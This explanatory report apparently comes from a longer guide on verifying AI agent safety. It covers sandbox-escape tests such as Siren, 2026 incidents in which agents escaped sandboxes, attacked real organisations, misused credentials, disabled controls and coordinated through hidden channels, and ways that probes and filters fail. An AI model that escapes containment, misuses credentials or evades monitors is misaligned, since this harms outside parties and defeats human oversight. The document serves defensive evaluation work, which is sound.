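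Siren tests whether agents are willing to leave a sandbox, so the gaps are easy to find. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Siren has 26 sandboxes, from light separation to full virtual machines, each with a configuration error or a publicly known flaw. The agent gets a routine system-administration job, and some of these jobs cannot be finished from inside the sandbox. The decoy is an important file, a credential or a service that imitates the internet. The instructions may stress urgency, describe what is at stake or ask for a thorough search, but they never permit the agent to leave. Claude generated the instructions, and AI judges rejected any that seemed unrealistic or gave permission to leave.

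The combinations make more than 1,700 scenarios, and Anthropic measures three outcomes in each:

- **Reaching outside:** the agent looked at something beyond the boundary or tried to access it.
- **Use:** the agent used the decoy.
- **Misaligned use:** the agent used the decoy in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows.

Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports misaligned use rates of 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for four newer models. In a typical case, the agent concludes that its task allows it to read a credential outside the sandbox and run a command with it. The PocketOS agent did much the same with its token.

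ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that the newer models fell for the trap only 0.6% to 1.6% of the time, but that figure leaves out the milder outcomes. The same models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. The higher range is more useful to a company that forbids its agent to open other teams' files, while the lower range is the better guide if reading does no harm and only misuse matters.

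Anthropic doesn't present any of these rates as an estimate of how often agents do this in real use. The scenarios are designed to be tempting, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. The scenarios are useful for re-verification because they are fixed. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that every model faces the same test, so a fall from 25.8% to about 1% can't come from easier questions.

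The drop could still come from something other than better behaviour. Anthropic credits part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. The newer models also suspected they were being tested more often than the older ones did, and Anthropic can't tell whether that suspicion made them more careful. A developer that doesn't know why a rate fell can't predict what would make it rise again.

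The test also covers less than the number of scenarios suggests. Each of the 26 sandboxes appears in about 65 scenarios. If results within a sandbox are only slightly correlated, with ρ = 0.1 in the earlier formula, the 1,700 scenarios are equivalent to about 230 independent ones. That is easily enough to distinguish 25.8% from 1.6%, but not 1.6% from 0.6%.

### What stated rules changed

Siren also shows that an agent's instructions strongly affect how often it reaches outside the sandbox. When Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions, the models reached outside 68% to 96% less often. The rules included not using credentials from outside the task and stopping to report when something is missing. The rate fell to about 2% or less for the newer models, but Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

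Pressure in the task affected the rate much less than the wording of the instructions did. Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed the rate by at most six percentage points, according to Faisal. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. An operator could easily add a phrase like "you have full control of this server" to stop its agent from asking trivial questions, and on this evidence even that small an edit calls for a new test.

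Giving the agent a tool to report flaws in the sandbox reduced how often it reached outside by 7 to 33 percentage points, perhaps because the agent could now do something other than exploit the flaw or give up. Anthropic then combined the rules and the reporting tool with a filter that checks each command before it runs. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 1,700 independent scenarios would put the rate below about 0.2%. If the scenarios are equivalent to only 230 independent ones, the upper limit is about 1.3%.

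The database company could adopt all three measures, but it has to add them to the deployed agent too. If only the sandbox version has the rules or the reporting tool, the company is testing a safer agent than the one its customers have.

### A sandbox inside a sandbox

An agent that escapes from a Siren sandbox enters a second one, which has no connection to the real world. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) describes an earlier test with the same arrangement. In that test, the agent tries to break out and succeeds if it retrieves a hidden item from the outer layer, which has no known vulnerabilities. Siren measures whether an agent chooses to escape, rather than whether it can. An agent that is willing to escape but not yet able may become dangerous the next time its skills improve.

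Nesting one sandbox inside another makes it possible to test the inner boundary. Testers can let an agent continue past it and see whether the agent reports the gap, looks around or uses what it finds. With only one sandbox, they would have to stop the agent as it escaped or risk real damage. Anthropic needed the second sandbox to safely distinguish the 21–32% that looked around from the 0.6–1.6% that misused what they found.

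The outer wall also protects against mistakes in the inner one. If the inner wall fails in one run in 100, the outer wall fails in one in 1,000, and the two failures are unrelated, an agent gets out in one run in 100,000. The failures are related if both walls use software with the same undiscovered flaw, or if one wrong network setting opens both. An agent skilled enough to defeat the first wall is also more likely than most to defeat the second. The company should use different technology for each wall and have different people check each one.

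### Tests built from real incidents

Siren's scenarios came from Anthropic's ideas about what might tempt an agent. Scenarios can also come from actual failures, which can include situations that nobody would have thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for very long periods. Once staff began using it, the model showed several kinds of unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

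In one case the model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then made the submission. The sandbox had been adequate for earlier models, which gave up after a few minutes when they met the same obstacle. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

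OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

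One of those "low severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI also notes that it could not rebuild the environments perfectly, and that the model might not attempt the same action twice. A run without an incident may therefore mean only that the problem didn't recur that time.

OpenAI says that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But it gives no figures, and it changed the training and the monitoring at the same time. It saw no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after restoring limited access.

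Anthropic has also re-enacted its own incidents, in which Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking tests. According to *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026), the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33% with newer models. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still alarming, and a general test with an average of 1% would have hidden it.

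Incident-based tests become less useful once a developer trains on them, because the model may learn those situations and little else. The database company can give its supplier half of the PocketOS-style cases and keep the rest private. If the agent improves only on the half the supplier received, the training has not generalized.

### When the test reached real systems

In 2026 several tests turned into live incidents, for different reasons. OpenAI's is the most troubling for anyone who builds sandboxes, because the sandbox had no intended way out. In July, agents taking a hacking test escaped through a flaw nobody knew about and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought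 the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

Those messages would have spoiled the test even if no agent had escaped. Twelve hundred agents that share what they learn are closer to one long run than to 1,200 independent cases, so a bound calculated from 3/n would be far too optimistic.

Anthropic's sandboxes leaked because of an ordinary mistake by its evaluation partner, Irregular, which misconfigured the tests and left the models connected to the internet. In one test, the fictional target company had the same name as a real internet domain. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to reach the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it in four runs. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually saw evidence that the target was real but continued, and in two runs it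 reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Other models reacted differently to similar evidence. InfoQ (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic prototype stopped its attack when it concluded that the account it had entered was unrelated to the test. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May during tests by the same firm, and that Google says the model stopped each time. Stopping at that point limits the damage, but the agent has already broken in.

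InfoQ reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident that its first scan had missed, even though the company was looking for break-ins and had complete transcripts.

In the incident described at the start, AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so no containment barrier failed. Staff were relying on the agents to stay within the simulated network, and some agents did not.

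Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was testing whether agents would do unauthorised things when given an impossible task, rather than testing hacking. It told them never to give up and asked them to find the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* recounts that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrator passwords and private test records. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had placed on the site.

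Trajectory Labs found out by reading the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and got past further network restrictions to return to the real site. The agents had also used a shared store of software packages as a message board, much as the agents in OpenAI's test had.

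From 26 October, Epoch agreed to take part in further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent over 65,000 more requests to the decoy. They behaved much as before, but this time Epoch could prepare. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* notes that Epoch did not verify this independently.

| Case (2026) | Access the testers intended | What failed | Scale |
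|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No way out | The sandbox, through an unknown flaw | About 700 of 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, disclosed from July | No way out | The partner's configuration | Four incidents, of which the first three involved six runs |
| AISI | Internet on, developers' filters off | Reliance on the agents to stay on target | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
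| Trajectory Labs, 20 October | The task pointed agents at a real organisation | No consent from Epoch, and too few protections | About 40 agents, 36,411 requests in three hours |
| Trajectory Labs, 23 October | A local copy of the site | Network restrictions around the copy | Some agents got back to the real site |
| Trajectory Labs, from 26 October | Internet on, with Epoch's agreement | No boundary, since Epoch had accepted the access | Over 65,000 requests |

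Testers were often slow to notice these incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered it four days later, according to its technical report. OpenAI's disclosure of its agents' role prompted Anthropic to check its old transcripts, some from April. Google learned in late July what its model had done in May. A company that tests its agent in a sandbox should assume it will be equally slow unless something raises an alarm while the agent is running.

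### What the testers changed

InfoQ reports that Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on 23 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and attributed the incidents to failures of operations and control. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It planned to add explicit boundaries in the agent's instructions, a procedure for checking that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a test. OpenAI's escape also persuaded Anthropic to harden the sandbox itself, since correct configuration doesn't protect against an unknown flaw.

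In its later assessment, Anthropic also blamed the models and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It added tests of this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no solution within the permitted targets, which an agent can pass only by giving up. Both accounts of the cause are right, because either a correct configuration or better-behaved models would have kept the activity inside the sandbox.

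On 1 October AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which it describes as an update on its recent security changes "and the work that remains". By then it was also using simulation to study the behaviour behind its own incident, an accident that had threatened real people. The Next Web reported one such test on 28 September. Every target was fake, and AISI can repeat the test on each new model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

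Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs now recommends strict isolation even for tests that have nothing to do with hacking. This seems right, since an impossible task led the agents in its own test to turn to hacking.

### Isolation makes a test safer and less realistic

Strict isolation makes tests less realistic. Many deployed agents routinely look up documentation, download software and send messages. In a sealed sandbox these actions fail or reach a simulated service, so the agent may give up on tasks it would normally finish, or realise that it is in a test. Some failures may also appear only with a real connection. Anthropic's audits missed the behaviour that its leaking sandboxes exposed, and OpenAI's long-running model first showed its worst behaviour in internal use. OpenAI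 concludes that test conditions will never fully match real ones, and that developers should combine tests with limited, closely monitored release.

The first reason to isolate tests is to protect people outside them. Epoch and the maintainer in AISI's incident had to deal with attacks from tests they knew nothing about. Re-verification increases this risk because it repeats the test on a schedule. The first three incidents Anthropic found occurred in about one of every 23,500 runs. At that rate, a company that ran 300,000 cases to confirm a very low failure rate would attack someone in about 13 of them. Database work is less likely than a hacking exercise to lead an agent outside the sandbox, but the company would still need a rate much lower than one in 23,500.

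Isolated tests can also reveal this behaviour. After its trouble with the live site, Trajectory Labs put agents in environments with no network and gave them a fake control that appeared to block the connection. The agents switched it off in all three complete runs. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the test showed the problem without sending Epoch any requests. If an agent behaves well in a sealed sandbox, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lacked a reason or an opportunity to misbehave.

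A more realistic sandbox may also be safer. Opus 4.7 went looking on the internet because it couldn't reach its simulated target, and some of Trajectory Labs' agents left the copied website after recognising it as a copy. A better imitation might have kept them all inside. Testers should therefore run each task themselves before giving it to an agent, and fix anything that doesn't work unless the obstacle is part of the test.

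Several measures recover some of the lost realism:

- **Local copies of outside resources.** The agent can install packages and read manuals as usual. Copies go out of date, and they can't cover a request that nobody expected, although a tool simulator can fill some gaps.
- **A gateway to a short list of real addresses.** This keeps information current. It is risky if the list includes any service that can fetch other pages, because an agent at Trajectory Labs got past a restriction through one.
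- **Domain names the tester owns.** If the sandbox leaks, an agent looking for the fictional company reaches the tester's own server. Names that internet standards reserve for testing are free, but a model may recognise them.
- **A person or program that can stop the run.** The tester keeps a connection but limits how long an agent can misuse it. Running ten agents at a time instead of 1,200 also limits the damage before anyone reacts.

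The tester can also measure how much isolation changes the agent's behaviour. The database company could run 200 harmless jobs, with no decoys or warnings, in the sealed sandbox and again with a restricted connection. If the agent finishes 95% with the connection and 60% without it, the sandbox is missing something the agent needs, and a clean safety result from it deserves little trust. If the rates match, there is less reason to doubt the result, but some doubt remains because the dangerous cases run only in the sealed version.

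The database agent is fairly easy to isolate. The warning, the token and the database all fit inside the sandbox, and the agent needs the internet mostly for manuals. An agent that books travel or answers strangers' emails is much harder to isolate because its job is to deal with outside systems and people. The company would have to imitate hundreds of websites and correspondents, and any imitation might behave differently from the original in the situation being tested.

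## Partial tests and substitute measures

A travel-booking agent deals with too many outside systems for anyone to copy them all, but its operator can still learn a good deal about its safety. The operator can test the stop command on its own, or let a new version read live requests without acting on them. It can also test a similar but safer system, or count how often the agent handled dangerous situations safely in real use. Each of these methods misses different failures.

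### Testing one part at a time

The simplest partial test takes the model out. A short program sends the harness the commands that a misbehaving model might send, and the tester checks whether the safeguards respond. For the database agent, the company could test these parts:

- **Stop command.** The program issues a harmless command every second. Someone presses stop, and the company counts the commands that still run.
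- **Permissions.** The program tries every type of command on a dummy database, using every credential the agent can reach. The company compares the results with a written list of what should work.
- **Filter.** The program sends destructive commands in plain form, then hides the same commands inside saved scripts.

These tests use few enough resources to run after every edit, and they involve no model that could recognise them as tests. The disguised commands matter because a filter may catch only the wording its testers thought of. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a detector that flagged harmful requests in plain wording but caught only 11% of them when they were framed persuasively.

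A system can fail even when each of its parts has passed its own test. Suppose the agent writes a clean-up script and schedules it for midnight. The filter allows this because saving a file and scheduling a job are ordinary actions. Someone presses stop before midnight, and the agent halts at once. At midnight the scheduler, which has its own permission to delete, runs the script and wipes the database. The filter, the stop command and the permissions all worked as they had in their tests, but nobody had tested whether stopping the agent also cancels the jobs it has scheduled.

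PocketOS's data loss similarly required two conditions together, a stray token with broad powers and backups stored on the same volume as the data. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. A test of the cloud provider's interface would have passed, since the interface is supposed to accept valid tokens. So would a test that only checked whether backups existed.

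*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends that organisations run complete workflows with all the tools and outside services, and check which files and records the agent changed. When a complete run is too dangerous, they can at least test parts in pairs, such as the stop command with the scheduler.

Plant engineers face the same problem with emergency shutdown valves. Closing one completely would interrupt production, so their partial tests usually move it only 10% to 20% of its travel, according to Control Engineering's *Understand partial-stroke testing*. This test finds a jammed valve, but not one that leaks when closed. Measuring more during the test reveals more. Chemical Processing describes four levels of testing, from no instruments to external sensors that measure turning force or pick up the sound of a leak.

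The same applies to the agent's stop command. A tester learns little from seeing the agent's window freeze. It would help to time the halt, read the harness's list of commands, and check the cloud provider's own log for anything that kept running. But the company can't assume that a partial test of the agent covers as much as a partial valve test. A valve uses the same stem and motor for the first 20% of its travel as for the rest, while an agent may behave differently at its fiftieth step, when a login has failed twice and a deadline is close, than it did in its first ten.

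### Limited tests on the live system

In *shadow running*, a new version of the agent receives live requests alongside the current version, but the harness withholds its actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines the method as running on real inputs while blocking external changes and irreversible actions. Unlike a replay, shadow running exposes the agent to current requests, files and delays.

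A model can perform much worse on live inputs than in its original tests. *The silent trial* describes an AI model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Researchers ran it on new patients without showing doctors its predictions, so its errors could not affect anyone's care. In the original tests, the model had ranked a random infant with a blockage above a random infant without one about 90% of the time. On the new patients this fell to 50%, no better than chance, partly because the patients' ages and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for such changes, the figure was between 85% and 91%.

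*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to agents that control robots. The sandbox found 60% of the detected faults, and shadow running found the other 40%. Unstable retries, which depended on live timing, never showed up in the sandbox. These percentages leave out any faults that both methods missed.

Shadow running works better for a filter than for an agent. A filter gives a separate verdict on each command, so a company can compare the old filter's verdicts with the new one's. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses this method for filter updates, then lets the new filter do the blocking for a limited share of traffic, and brings back the old one if results get worse. Once the harness withholds an agent's command, it has no real result to return, so the test must stop there or continue with an invented result, as in a replay. Shadow running can also miss rare demands. If there are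 two warnings a year, a month of shadow running has only about a 15% chance of including one.

In a *dry run*, a tool reports what a command would do without doing it. The company could switch every destructive command to this mode and see which ones the agent still tries to carry out after reading the preview. At PocketOS, a preview might have shown that the backups were on the volume the agent was about to delete. But the preview may run different code from the real command and skip some permission checks. An agent that knows it is only getting previews also has less reason to be careful.

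Developers often release a new version to a small share of users first. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that returning to the old version doesn't undo irreversible effects. It suggests that a small release may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, while shadow running or human approval may suit one that can change records.

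Suppose a supplier whose agents face 20,000 warnings a year gives a new version to 1% of its customers for a month, during which they get about 17 warnings. If the new version ignores 2% of warnings, the chance of seeing the fault during the trial is about 29%, and each failure deletes a customer's database. The small release reduces the number of customers harmed but not the harm to each one. If a person must approve every deletion during the trial, the same failures appear as rejected requests instead of lost databases.

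An announced drill comes close to a full live test of the stop command. The company picks a quiet hour, tells everyone on duty and gives the agent a long task that is easy to undo, such as building temporary tables. Someone presses stop while a colleague stands ready to revoke the agent's access. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, recommends deciding in advance which signals will trigger a rollback and how quickly it must happen. The drill might require that no new command runs more than two seconds after someone presses stop. Because everyone on duty expects the drill, it can't show whether anyone would notice a runaway agent at night.

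| Test | What must be reversible | Who must agree | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nothing, if the harness withholds every change | Those responsible for the data that the second copy reads | Read-only access that the agent can't alter |
| Dry run | Nothing, if the preview changes nothing | The system's owner | An earlier check of the preview mode on a dummy target |
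| Small release | Everything the agent can do without approval | The customers in the trial | Few customers, and human approval for irreversible actions |
| Announced drill | The task the agent is doing | The owner and the staff on duty | Someone who can cut off the agent's access within seconds |

Even a test that changes nothing may need permission. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that shadow running on patient data needs approval from an ethics board, though the process is usually faster. Consent also covers only the people who give it, so Epoch AI could agree to further tests of its own website, but not on behalf of anyone else the agents might reach.

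### Opposite rules in European finance

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to assess and validate their algorithmic trading systems every year. Firms must test in environments separate from production, and their yearly stress tests must not affect the production environment. They must also have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

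A kill function can't reverse completed trades, just as an agent's stop command can't restore a deleted database. The company therefore also needs to know how much damage the agent could do before someone stops it.

By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial firms to test their defences against hackers on live production systems. They must have a penetration test, which is a simulated attack, at least every three years, according to the rule reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. *DORA*, from Austria's financial regulator (FMA), describes a controlled test that copies the methods of real attackers. Firms that use their own staff as testers must hire outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders.

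It makes sense to test a trading algorithm off the live market, because a faulty one could harm strangers and a firm can feed a copy realistic orders. It also makes sense to test defenses against hackers on the live system, because hackers get in through things that a copy tends to leave out, such as a forgotten server or an old password. Human testers can also stop once they have shown that they could get in, whereas agents in some of the tests that leaked went on attacking.

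The database company can use both approaches for different parts of its system. People can search the live system for stray tokens and overly broad permissions, which might have saved PocketOS, and test the agent's behaviour only in the sandbox. The timetables fit less well, because with four model updates a year, a three-year interval would span 12 updates. The comparison with trading is also limited, because an AI agent might recognise a test environment and change its behaviour, which a conventional trading program can't do.

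### Smaller models and copies without credentials

A *proxy* is a quantity or system that testers examine in place of the one that matters. Testers often use a smaller model from the same family because it costs less to run and is less able to break out of a sandbox. They can also use an older version, which has a longer record. The company could also run a copy of today's agent on the live system without credentials and count how often it tries to delete something.

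That copy is harmless only if it can't reach a working credential, such as the stray token at PocketOS. The copy also can't show what the agent would do after a command succeeds.

Some evidence suggests that related models behave alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varies less within a model family than between families. Between two generations of small Llama models, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and compliance with harmful requests stayed below 0.12%.

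A smaller model can be either more or less safe than its larger sibling. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaving agents, the smallest GPT-5.4 model misbehaved in 18.5% of cases, the middle one in 14.3% and the largest in 12.5%. A company that tested only the smallest would have overestimated the risk from the larger two, a fairly safe mistake. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found the reverse when it measured how far models silently override their task on safety topics. The measure rose from 12.7 percentage points in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 44.3 in one with 70 billion.

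*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives a plausible reason for these mixed results. In some tests, the larger model read its tools' source code and found settings to exploit, while the smaller one ran the tools as provided. In others, only the larger model recognised the ethical or legal problem and refused. For the database agent, this means a small model might pass only because it fails to consider looking for a token.

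Testing small models of several sizes and extending the trend to larger ones can also mislead. In the preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) considers how much effort it takes to keep a risk at a fixed level as models grow. If several kinds of failure grow at different rates, the fastest-growing kind eventually dominates, so a trend fitted to small models underestimates the effort needed for large ones.

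Suppose one kind of failure needs 90 units of effort and doubles with each tenfold increase in model size, while another needs 10 units and grows tenfold. Across four model sizes, the total effort is 100, 280, 1,360 and 10,720 units. Someone who measured only the two smallest models and assumed the total would keep growing 2.8-fold would forecast about 2,200 units for the largest.

### Reading a model's activations

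Testers can also look at a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small program that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether a request is harmful. A supplier could train a probe on sandbox runs in which the database agent was about to ignore a warning, then use it to watch for the same pattern during ordinary work. Companies that rent a closed model can't see its activations, so probes are mainly useful to developers and to companies that run open models themselves.

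Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. New designs helped, but attackers who adapted to the probes still often got past them. The weakness on long texts matters for the database agent because some of its failures might appear only after hours of work.

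Updating a model can make the probes that monitor it less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the activations of two open models, altered the models and applied the same probes again. Duan scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in fewer than 4% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven unusable.

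The information was usually still in the model, but in a different form. Training a new probe on the altered model typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. Probes for personal data lost the most accuracy and probes for refusal the least, so a supplier can't treat one probe still working as evidence that another does. Duan recommends re-checking probes after any fine-tuning.

A probe's false-alarm rate can also change substantially while its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the model with an updated one. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1% to 15%, though no AUC changed by more than 0.006.

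For example, suppose harmless requests score between 0 and 5, harmful ones score between 8 and 10, and the alarm goes off at 6. If an update adds 3 to every score, the probe still ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, but harmless requests that used to score 3 or more now set off the alarm. A supplier that treated the alarms as a measure of behaviour would think harmful requests had surged. If scores fell instead, the probe could miss a real problem.

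Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by scoring a stored set of harmless requests with the new model and resetting the threshold. This step is also necessary after other repairs. Duan fixed all 111 damaged probes in one experiment by converting the new activations into the old form, but when Shire and Kim tried this kind of repair, the false-alarm rate was often still off by a factor of more than 1.5.

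Probe readings can shift just when a model's behaviour gets worse. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models that were trained on problems, some of which had no derivable answer, and that in some runs learned to bluff. A positive probe reading was supposed to mean that a problem had an answer. In ten runs that ended in bluffing, the average reading for unanswerable problems was between +2 and +13, which the original threshold would class as answerable. In the honest runs it was between −18 and −9. The probe still separated the two kinds of problem in the bluffing runs, with an AUC of at least 0.92.

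Using a probe in training can make it unreliable as a test. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that an unchanged probe's score may fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. A probe may also add little to simpler tests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* found that harm probes did no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false-alarm rate. If the company can replay a warning and see whether the agent stops, it should do that before relying on a probe.

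### When to trust a proxy

A company should trust a proxy only if its results have changed with the real property across several versions, including at least one in which the property got worse. If the full agent has passed every test so far, nobody knows whether the proxy would reveal a decline in the property. The company can find out by deliberately weakening the agent's instructions in a sandbox and checking whether the proxy's result worsens too.

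Even a perfect record can mislead after an update. Suppose a supplier tests both a small model and the full agent in a sandbox, and records how often each ignores a warning:

| Version | Small model | Full agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 2% | 5% |

Through four versions, the small model's rate is exactly twice the full agent's. From this pattern, the supplier would predict a rate of 1% for version 5 of the full agent. But the pattern holds only while both models fail for the same reasons, and version 5 of the full agent has learned to search other folders for tokens, which the small model can't do well enough to cause trouble.

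*The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more flattery. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0 the order reversed, with Pro at 1.46 and Flash at 1.53. Someone who estimated Pro's new score by adding the old difference of 0.23 to Flash's new score would have predicted 1.76 and missed most of Pro's improvement. This estimate would have made Pro look more sycophantic than it was, but a reversal in the other direction would hide worsening sycophancy.

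*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proposes a rule for chemistry, materials science and machine learning that also suits this problem. Researchers may use predictions to decide what to try, but they must base any certified conclusion on a real evaluation. The paper also shows that choosing the candidate with the best predicted score tends to select one whose predicted score is too high. So if the company tries 20 sets of instructions on a small model and keeps the best, it should expect worse results from the full agent than from the small model. A bad proxy result is a good reason to test the agent early, but the company shouldn't extend the validity period of an old test because of a good proxy result.

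### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States has used substitute methods to assess its nuclear weapons since it stopped explosive tests in 1992. *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, states that component tests are not enough because the nuclear explosive package works only as a whole. NNSA (2022), the agency in charge of the weapons, describes inspections, flight tests with instruments in place of the nuclear package, and simulations that use data from past explosive tests.

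Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command write separate assessments, which GAO says must reach the president by 1 March and Congress by 15 March. The directors also state whether the country needs to resume explosive tests. According to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, the US energy secretary told senators in May 2026 that the directors had again certified the weapons as reliable. President Trump had ordered nuclear tests to resume in October 2025, but Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) reported in March that officials had not decided what a testing programme would look like.

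The database company could copy the yearly assessment. Its head of engineering, its head of security and someone from its supplier could each write down whether they still trust the substitute tests, and whether only a live test could settle the remaining doubts. Writing separate statements prevents one expert's doubts from being lost in a group verdict.

The company, though, has far less evidence than US nuclear scientists, who can check their simulations against data from the country's 1,030 nuclear tests. Warheads also age slowly and can't recognise a test, whereas the agent may have a new model every three months and may be able to tell when it is being tested. Good substitutes are also expensive. GAO notes that NNSA depends on unique facilities, many of them decades old, and a highly skilled workforce.

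### Counting real incidents as tests

Real use sometimes tests the agent without anyone arranging it. Every warning about a destructive command is a fully realistic test, and it does no harm unless the agent fails. The company should therefore record every warning and what followed, including when the agent stopped. If the agent tried to continue and a filter blocked the command, that is a near miss, which counts as a failure by the agent even though the filter worked.

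This evidence builds up slowly for a small company. Ten warnings in five years without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%. For a supplier with 20,000 warnings a year, a year with no reported failures gives the same 0.015% limit as a replay with no failures, but only if the supplier hears about every failure. If customers report one failure in four, that year counts as only 5,000 warnings, and the limit rises to 0.06%.

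The supplier can estimate how many failures it misses by looking for them in two independent ways. Suppose customers report 12 deletions in a year and an automatic search of the logs finds 20, with six on both lists. The search found half of the customers' cases, so it probably found about half of all deletions, which gives a total of 40, compared with 26 on the two lists combined. If large deletions are more likely to appear on both lists, 40 is too low.

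Public incident records can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out the cases where an agent stopped in time. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), for example, summarises one failure but can't show how many other agents received a similar warning that week and stopped. Public records are more useful as a source of new test cases.

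The number of reports can also change while the agent stays the same. Staff may report more near misses after an accident makes the news, and fewer if their manager blames them for each one. Before treating a drop in reports as an improvement, the company should check whether the log search shows the same drop.

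## Does a test result carry over to the live system?

By June the database company could have a thick folder of good results. The agent stopped in all 200 sandbox tasks, it stopped in the replays, and the stop command worked in the drill. None of this was a real demand, though. To conclude that the live agent will stop at its next real warning, the company has to accept four premises:

1. The system it tested is the system it runs.
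2. The test situations resemble the demands that arise in real use.
3. The agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test.
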